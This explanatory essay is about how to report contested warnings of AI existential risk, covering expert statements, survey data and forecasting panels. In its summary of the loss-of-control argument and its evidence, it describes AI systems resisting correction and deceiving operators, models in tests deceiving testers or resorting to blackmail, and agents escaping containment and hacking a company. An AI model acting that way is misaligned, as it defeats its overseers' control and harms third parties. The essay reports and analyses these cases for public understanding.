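# Presenting Serious Minority Arguments About AI Risk Without Treating Them as Consensus

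## What are the severe warnings about AI, and why are they hard to present fairly?

Some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others of equal standing think this is very unlikely, or that nobody can estimate its probability. The disputed danger is called existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Journalists, commentators and others who explain the dispute have to do so while it is unresolved, mostly for people who can't check the technical claims.

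The debate goes back to online forums in the 1990s, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* It reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026.

### The statements of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and explained why on X. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, working on the early training of large models. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Coxon said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI that is smarter than the most able people; nobody has built it.) Coxon also wrote that colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of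 the decade". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that night (9 September in London). Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. "Jacob is correct here", Hubinger wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He rated the risk from present models as low. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the exchange and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* made explicit that the figure was Hubinger's own, not the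 company's.

On 9 September the BBC programme *Newsnight* put the figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes his answer most fully. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," Hinton said, adding, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." He said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. A day later Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, as warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

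These warnings don't quite add up to a single warning. Coxon reported what other people believe could happen by about 2030. Hubinger gave a personal estimate for the period to 2036, as a minimum. Hinton found someone else's number reasonable but denied that anyone has a method for producing such numbers. Christiano gave no number and warned about losing control, which is a different event from extinction, but added that most people could die.

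Hubinger's 10% is a credence, the degree to which a person believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100%. In AI circles, a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom), though definitions and time spans vary. Hinton later denied predicting that AI will wipe people out, in an October interview with the *Guardian* that Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* summarised. He said the number was meant to convey "a really serious possibility", in the way that a 10% chance of a crash would keep anyone off a bus.

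### The argument behind the numbers

The September posts contain almost none of the reasoning. Hubinger did not describe how AI would kill everyone, and Coxon did not set out an argument. The reasoning comes from an older literature whose best-known popular statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* boils the case down to a few mechanics. With one addition, about why a system would resist correction, it runs like this:

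1. AI can become more capable than people at most things that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion and research. Nothing known stops it at the human level.
2. The change could come quickly, because AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it might squeeze years of progress into weeks.
3. Developers do not write a model's goals; training shapes them. Nobody has a method that would reliably give a system smarter than its overseers the goals they want, so the outcome may be misalignment, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developers or users want.
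4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and avoids correction. A capable misaligned system would therefore tend to resist its operators or deceive them.
5. Each company expects its rivals to press on, so companies may deploy such systems before anyone has solved the problem. If people then lose control, they may not get it back.

This claim is conditional, so it describes what would follow from an event without predicting the event. The evidence for the links is uneven. Financial Express mentions experiments at Anthropic in which models deceived their testers or resorted to blackmail. These experiments bear on the claims about goals and resistance, though their settings were simulated. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke containment, meaning they got outside the environment and permissions their operators intended, and hacked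 another company. How much that incident proves is a separate question.

The chain of argument also stops at loss of control. Getting from there to human extinction takes a further step, and this is the weakest part of the warnings. On *Newsnight*, Hinton answered with a list: an AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, design viruses, mount cyberattacks, or use "countless other ways". Some of those dangers don't require a misaligned system. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separates two paths to catastrophe, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. If a story blends the two, the plausibility of AI-assisted weapons will tend to make the much more contested claim that AI will turn on its makers seem more plausible too.

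### The main opposing positions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is limited by how quickly institutions change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a very capable model has little power until people give it some, and organisations seldom give a system consequential work before it has proved itself on less consequential work. Audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes can then provide much of the protection. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about accidents, misuse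 and concentrated power. They class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

People who hold the "normal technology" view and those who issue the warnings disagree partly about how fast people delegate to AI, which can be observed. A rush to give unproven agents control of important systems would count against the "normal technology" view, though better test scores would not refute it. Some people think they already see such a rush. "We are handing over more and more power to it," David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the L.A. Times.

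Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and long led AI research at Meta, rejects this line of thought entirely. *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, a New York Times opinion essay, reports that he finds discussions of existential risk ridiculous and regards AI as "an amplifier of human intelligence". LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave a reason in a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, arguing that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that intelligence alone does not create one. People on the other side reply that their argument needs no such drive, because a system with any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Whether real systems pursue goals that single-mindedly is an empirical question that neither side has settled.

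Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI companies, thinks the warnings are premature about what AI can do, partly right about the companies' hubris, and unconvincing about extinction. In a first reaction, quoted by Talking Points Memo, Marcus disagreed with Coxon about timing and wrote that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but called the thread a "plausible" firsthand view of the thinking inside the two companies. The blogger who quoted the passage took it to mean that the warning itself was "not implausible". Two days after the resignation, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) was blunter and wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but granted that superintelligence will presumably arrive at some point and that AI poses many real risks. Marcus objects that nobody from that camp has explained with any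 sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from motive to killing every human.

Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate interference with the climate as possible means of extinction. They concluded that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting one would face large obstacles. In the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer calls predictions of extinction by AI "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions.

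### Possibility, argument, forecast, consensus

Much of the confusion in coverage comes from treating four kinds of claims as one. Each needs different support, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

| Claim | An AI sentence of that kind | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI could kill all humans. | A coherent path to the outcome that no known fact rules out |
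| Serious argument | If companies build systems far more capable than people before anyone can reliably set such systems' goals, people will probably lose the ability to correct them. | Explicit premises, some support for each, and answers to the main objections |
| Forecast | There is a 10% chance that AI kills all humans before 9 September 2036. | A defined event, a date, and grounds for trusting the forecaster or the method |
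| Consensus | The great majority of AI researchers agree that today's chatbots cannot take control of humanity. | Evidence of what a named group believes, and shared evidence behind the agreement |

An argument can be serious even if its conclusion is false. Its seriousness depends on how well its premises hold up to inspection, not on how famous its proponent is. A forecast gives a probability for a defined event by a defined date, and someone can make one without a worked-out argument. Hinton told CNN, in a remark repeated by International Business Times, that anyone who offers such probabilities about AI "is really just making a wild guess". LeCun agrees with Hinton on that narrow point.

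Consensus here means that the great majority of the relevant experts agree on a stated claim, largely because of shared evidence. A minority view is a stated claim that less than half of a named group of experts accepts. Both definitions specify a stated claim because the same researchers may overwhelmingly accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and overwhelmingly reject that it probably will. The New York Times essay points out that physicists concluded within months of the discovery of nuclear fission that it could yield a bomb, and that no comparable agreement exists on the dangers of AI. But the physicists had agreed only that a bomb was possible, not on the odds of a nuclear war. Similarly, the one-sentence statement that Bengio and many others signed in 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" but gave no probability, so a signer could put the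 risk at 1% or 50%.

The consensus sentence in the table is about present systems because the two sides agree most about them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity, and Hubinger's worry is also about future systems.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A reporter would normally test a warning like Coxon's by asking what the speaker knows, what the speaker stands to gain, and what evidence others can inspect. None of these questions has a clear answer here. Coxon and Hubinger have seen work that outsiders have not, but knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how a species dies out. Marcus complains that the media rarely distinguish between the two kinds of expertise.

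The motives behind the warnings are also hard to judge. Critics suspect the companies of advertising the power of their products, or of inviting regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That answers the suspicion about Coxon, but not about the colleagues who stayed. The most vocal people who reject the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, said of Hinton's figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton's reply, reported in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026), mentioned Nvidia's commercial interest. An interest is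 a reason to examine a claim more closely, but it does not make the claim false.

Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and that it "seems reckless not to take them seriously". A headline has room for only one of these judgements, though both are defensible.

Coverage tends to fail in one of two ways. It may present a disputed view as settled. A report on GDN Online said the debate had moved on from whether AI truly poses a risk to how big the risk is, which LeCun would dispute. Or it may present a serious view as fringe. The L.A. Times column that quotes Vermeer states that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind, although Vermeer's own study did not rule it out. The standfirst to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in *Prospect* magazine, calls the extinction scenario a story that the AI industry has imposed. Giving each side half the space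 does not always fix the problem, because it can create false balance, where two positions get equal standing despite very unequal evidence or expert support.

These errors harm different people. When coverage presents the severe view as settled, it first harms readers, who may adopt fears or plan around a date that the evidence does not support. It may also draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now and toward a hypothetical catastrophe, a worry that the L.A. Times column raises in passing. Everyone loses something if lawmakers block useful technology because of a guess. The researchers who gave the warning also lose credibility later if 2030 passes uneventfully and the public remembers them as predicting a catastrophe when they had only said there was a chance of one.

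When coverage presents a serious view as fringe, the harm depends on whether the view is correct. If it is wrong, the harm is modest. Some researchers suffer undeserved ridicule, and insiders with other concerns may keep quiet. If it is right, the harm falls on everybody, including people who never read the story and people not yet born. Hinton was talking about this case when he told the *Guardian* that with AI "you don't get a second chance". This difference in stakes is a good reason to report the argument carefully, but not to overstate its support, since the same reasoning would favour any prediction of the end of the world, however weak the argument for it.

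## Is the severe view a minority view among experts?

The answer depends on the claim and the group of experts. In the largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities, most gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something about as bad. Few experts think such an outcome is nearly certain, even among people who work on existential risk. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most, about 3% named existential risk. These findings are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

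### The odds that AI researchers give

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that first polled AI researchers in 2016. In October 2023, its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

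Extinction came up twice in the survey. Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of AI, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among possible outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent got one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction itself.

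| Event that respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcomes, assuming machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes that outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
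| Future AI advances cause that outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. It does not mean that researchers agree on 5%. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. Only one of them answered 5%, but their median is 5%, their mean is 16.2%, and the middle half of their answers spans 19 percentage points. Grace and her colleagues got the same three statistics for the general extinction question.

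The 5% median is a probability estimate, not the share of researchers who expect extinction. The closest the results come to such a share is that about one in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 25% or more. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

At a threshold of 10%, the majority becomes doubtful. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and only the question about loss of control produced a majority. Yet extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. A writer who reports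 that most AI researchers see at least a 10% risk is relying on one of four wordings.

The respondents also judged some of the steps in the argument behind the warnings, and their support for those steps varies:

- **Rapid self-improvement.** Asked whether AI that does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.
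- **Misalignment.** After reading a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.
- **Power-seeking.** Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance.

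The argument for catastrophe depends most on the step that these researchers found least likely, though they did not dismiss it.

Their views on policy don't neatly match their probabilities either. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but the question's definition of safety research included making ordinary models easier to interpret as well as work on existential risk, so the 70% figure doesn't measure concern about extinction alone. No side had a majority on the pace of progress, with 35% saying they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress slowed down and 38% if it sped up. Fifty-five per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. People can therefore cite this survey to show that AI researchers take the danger seriously or that they think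 the public is confused about it.

The survey is now three years old, and opinions about timing were already changing fast when Grace and her colleagues ran it. Between 2022 and 2023, the pooled forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median answers on extinction did not change over the same period. That is some reason to think that views on danger change more slowly than views on timing, but a weak basis for assuming that views on danger have stayed the same since 2023.

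AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but as late as June 2026 its *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon". In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania describes a chart from a December 2024 survey of researchers. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania does not name the survey. If it was the one by AI Impacts, the typical estimate may have doubled, but until AI Impacts publishes its results, the 2023 figures are the ones to quote.

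In one small poll after the warnings of September 2026, the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while just under 10% expected an extremely negative effect. "Plausible" and "major risk" are too loose to convert into a probability of extinction, but the poll does suggest that outright dismissal is also rare among researchers.

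### Does the AI Impacts survey exaggerate the worry?

Several researchers criticized the survey when its results came out in January 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected that the survey told respondents to assume machines will surpass people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

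Dietterich is right about the question on long-run effects. But the three questions about extinction did not contain the assumption he objects to, and their medians were the same or higher, so his objection does not affect most of the result.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism or specifying what the imagined AI could do and when. This criticism is harder to answer, and Grace concedes part of it by accepting in the FAQ that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which people survive without any say over what happens, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.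 Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind.

Other critics questioned who had answered the survey. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Some researchers suspected that people close to the movement had been especially keen to respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her for more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people, and that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

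In replying to concerns about non-response, Grace separates people who started the survey from people who never did. Skipping and quitting can't have mattered much among those who started, because about 95% reached the end and, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The often-repeated idea that only a handful of respondents answered the extinction questions comes from the random assignment, which gave each person only one of three versions.

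AI Impacts has only indirect evidence about the people who never started the survey, though some of it is good. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about it gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. AI safety activists are therefore very unlikely to have produced the result by responding in large numbers.

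Known differences between groups could bias the survey's results in either direction. Women responded less often than men and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but gave higher estimates of risk.

That leaves people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and didn't answer them. Grace estimates that they make up around 15% of those who look at the questions, and argues that many of them leave before extinction comes up on the third page. In the question on long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. In the worst case, where everyone who left would have given less than 5%, the share among all who looked would fall to 49%. So the majority for "at least 5%" would remain under any ordinary amount of this bias, but it isn't a large majority, and the opinions of the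 many researchers who never opened the survey are unknown.

Dietterich's broadest criticism was that most people who fill in such a survey are not doing a careful risk analysis. Grace and her colleagues agree that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and they cite the effects of question wording as a sign of this. People may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller, which is a problem with the answer format. Grace argues that the survey can correct the assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The answers can serve that purpose if they are sincere, even if they are inaccurate.

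### What worries researchers most

In October 2025 Ananya Karanam answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". The UCL team had surveyed more than 4,000 researchers from universities, industry and government in over 90 countries. One open-ended question was "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam read and sorted all 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

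The related category of alignment and control got 4.0%, which Karanam mentions as a sign that such worries have spread beyond Silicon Valley. Two smaller related categories, the development of superintelligent or sentient systems and disempowerment, got 2.0% and 1.0%. Some answers fell into more than one category, so the combined total for these four, about 10%, is an upper limit on the share of answers that raised any of these concerns.

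AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey's methods. The response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey, and the UCL researchers excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Because the two surveys compete, there is reason to check the comparison, but that doesn't make the figures wrong. These weaknesses matter less for this finding, because no plausible bias would turn 3% into a majority.

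The survey result does not show that AI researchers are unconcerned about extinction. Respondents could name only one greatest worry, and the 97% who did not name extinction did not say that it was impossible, or even unlikely. About 91% did not name misinformation, so the same reasoning would suggest that researchers are unconcerned about that too. The result is, however, evidence against stories that portray AI researchers as preoccupied with doom.

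The two surveys agree more closely on this point than their headlines do. When Grace and her colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest figure for any scenario. The figure was 73% both for rulers using AI to control their populations and for groups using it to make dangerous tools such as engineered viruses.

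### What forecasting panels add

AI researchers know the technology, but few have had their predictions scored. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to make up for this by asking the same questions of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The institute recruits its forecasters, so its panels have no response rate comparable to a survey's.

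Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Participants made individual forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant years the organisers also asked each participant to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored those predictions. Rose Hadshar and the institute wrote up the results on AI.

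The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks its members new questions in each wave. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP uses the word "expert" broadly. The 277 experts who took part in an earlier wave included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

The medians below concern two events. Extinction means that AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. A catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

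| Forecasters | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
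| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall LEAP figures for experts up to 2050 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Those for 2100 and for superforecasters come from a Bloomberg article, as retold in Greek in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. The two conditional rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. The 10% is conditional on a scenario, so quoting it without that condition doubles the median expert's overall forecast.

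The AI experts in the tournament gave a median 3% chance of extinction by 2100, below the 5% typical of AI Impacts' respondents. The two figures measure different outcomes, since AI Impacts counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while the tournament counted only a world with almost nobody left.

The superforecasters gave about an eighth of the experts' figure, but this does not settle who is right, because their record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that such skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. Participants who were better at predicting the others' answers also tended to give lower risks, which favours the sceptics if that ability goes with accuracy. But superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, and their advantage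 came from predicting other superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, so a single average would not represent either group's view.

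Most superforecasters in the tournament would reject the claim that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity this century, but as a group they thought the risk deserved more resources. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. AI came second, behind nuclear weapons, only when superforecasters had to allocate $50 billion from scratch at the end of the tournament.

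The 2022 and 2026 panels have different members, so differences between their forecasts don't show that anyone changed their mind. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is lower in LEAP, the 2026 panel, at 5% against 12% in 2022. But the superforecasters' median for 2030 is ten times higher in LEAP, though still only 0.1%.

Expert estimates depend far more on which event the poll asks about than on the year of the poll. In the same wave of LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date. A story could cite either figure as an expert estimate of "major" harm from AI.

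None of these polls asked about Hubinger's figure, a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. But anyone who accepts that figure must also give more than 10% to the broader event that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. In June, at least half of the LEAP experts gave that event 2% or less, so Hubinger's estimate was a minority view among them. The panel closed before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July and before the September warnings, so some members may think differently now.

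### Groups chosen for their interest in the danger

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a small summit for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work gave a probability for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. All of them gave at least 5%, and the highest answer was 95%. The figures cover only people who agreed to publication, and organisers had invited the group because of its work on such dangers, so the 25% is not a fair measure of what "AI experts" in general think. It is still useful evidence about the people who work on the problem, most of whom were far from certain of doom. Only nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or more. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

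The same people disagreed about where additional effort should go. About 73% wanted their community to put more resources into preventing people from seizing power with the help of AI. The average answer leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the danger described in the September warnings. The question was about additional resources in a field that already spends heavily on misalignment, so this result doesn't mean that the respondents considered the danger small.

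Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group of specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. They questioned 272 people from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The researchers could track two of their four recruitment channels, and of the 826 people they invited through those two, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form.

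For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the participants divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, up to "catastrophic", over the five years to 2030. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 10% or more for 18 of the 24. LEAP's figure for the same year was 0.3%, but most of the gap comes from the definition. Catastrophic harm here included more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses or a collapse of democratic norms. False information reached 12.8% on this scale, though hardly anyone expects it to cause human extinction soon. Misalignment came to roughly 17%, or 9% if companies and governments took sensible, affordable precautions.

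These figures are means, so a few very high answers can pull them upwards. People rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers. They also warn against combining the 18 figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, because they didn't ask participants to estimate that and the risks are probably linked. The study is good evidence that specialists expect serious trouble from AI soon, but it contains no estimate of the probability of extinction.

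When these AI risk specialists could pick the three risks that concerned them most, their choices were spread out much as the UCL answers had been. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, so no single risk was a top concern for most participants.

The newest poll with a definition close to existential risk is from November 2026, when the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Some respondents considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others thought too little was known for any estimate, according to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The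 summary gives no median or head counts, so it doesn't show whether the three professors were typical or whether the doubters were a majority.

People who decline to give a number are a problem for every poll of this kind. A median covers only those who answered, so it leaves out anyone who thinks the probability is unknowable, even though "nobody can estimate this" is itself a position in the dispute. *Svenska Dagbladet* at least made that group visible.

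### Which claims have a majority

A reporter can safely call belief in near-certain doom a minority view. The claim that the risk is at least 5% is a minority view among superforecasters but not among AI researchers. In the table, "near-certain doom" means a probability of 90% or more for extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and "at least 5%" refers to the same outcome unless the cell names another. The forecasting panels considered only outcomes up to 2100 and did not count disempowerment without mass death. "Deserves priority" means that the subject should get more attention or resources than it does now.

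| Group | Near-certain doom | At least 5% | Deserves priority | My greatest worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts 2023 | Minority | Majority | Majority (70%, for safety research in general) | Not asked |
| AI researchers, UCL | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Minority (3%) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Minority | Minority; majority for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | AI got the largest share of extra money; no head count | Not asked |
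| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Minority | Minority | AI got the largest share of extra money; no head count | Not asked |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Minority | Extinction not asked; at least half for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | Not asked | Not asked |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Minority | Minority, even for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | Not asked | Not asked |
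| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Minority | Majority (all 59) | Majority for takeover by people using AI; slight average lean against for misaligned AI | Not asked |
| AI risk specialists, MIT and Queensland 2025 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Minority for every risk, even with three choices each |
| Nordic researchers, November 2026 | Minority (highest answers 60–80%) | Share not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

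## What makes a minority argument worth taking seriously?

Knowing that most experts reject a claim is not enough to decide whether it deserves attention, because some minority views are mistaken and others are right before the majority notices. Most commentators can't settle the technical question themselves, so they have to judge the experts and their arguments as outsiders.

### Choosing between experts without being one

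In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a person with no expertise can reasonably trust one expert more than a rival. He assumed that this person has no time to retrain, and listed five kinds of evidence they can still use: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, the judgement of third parties (including whoever awards degrees), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

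Arguments are of limited help to non-specialists because many of their premises are esoteric, meaning that only specialists can check them. In the argument for AI catastrophe, anyone can see that AI companies are racing each other, but few people can judge whether a training method will give a model the goals its developers want. Non-specialists can still watch how experts debate. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answers back, Goldman counts that as some evidence of greater expertise, even for a listener who can't assess the answers. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only mean that someone has practised.

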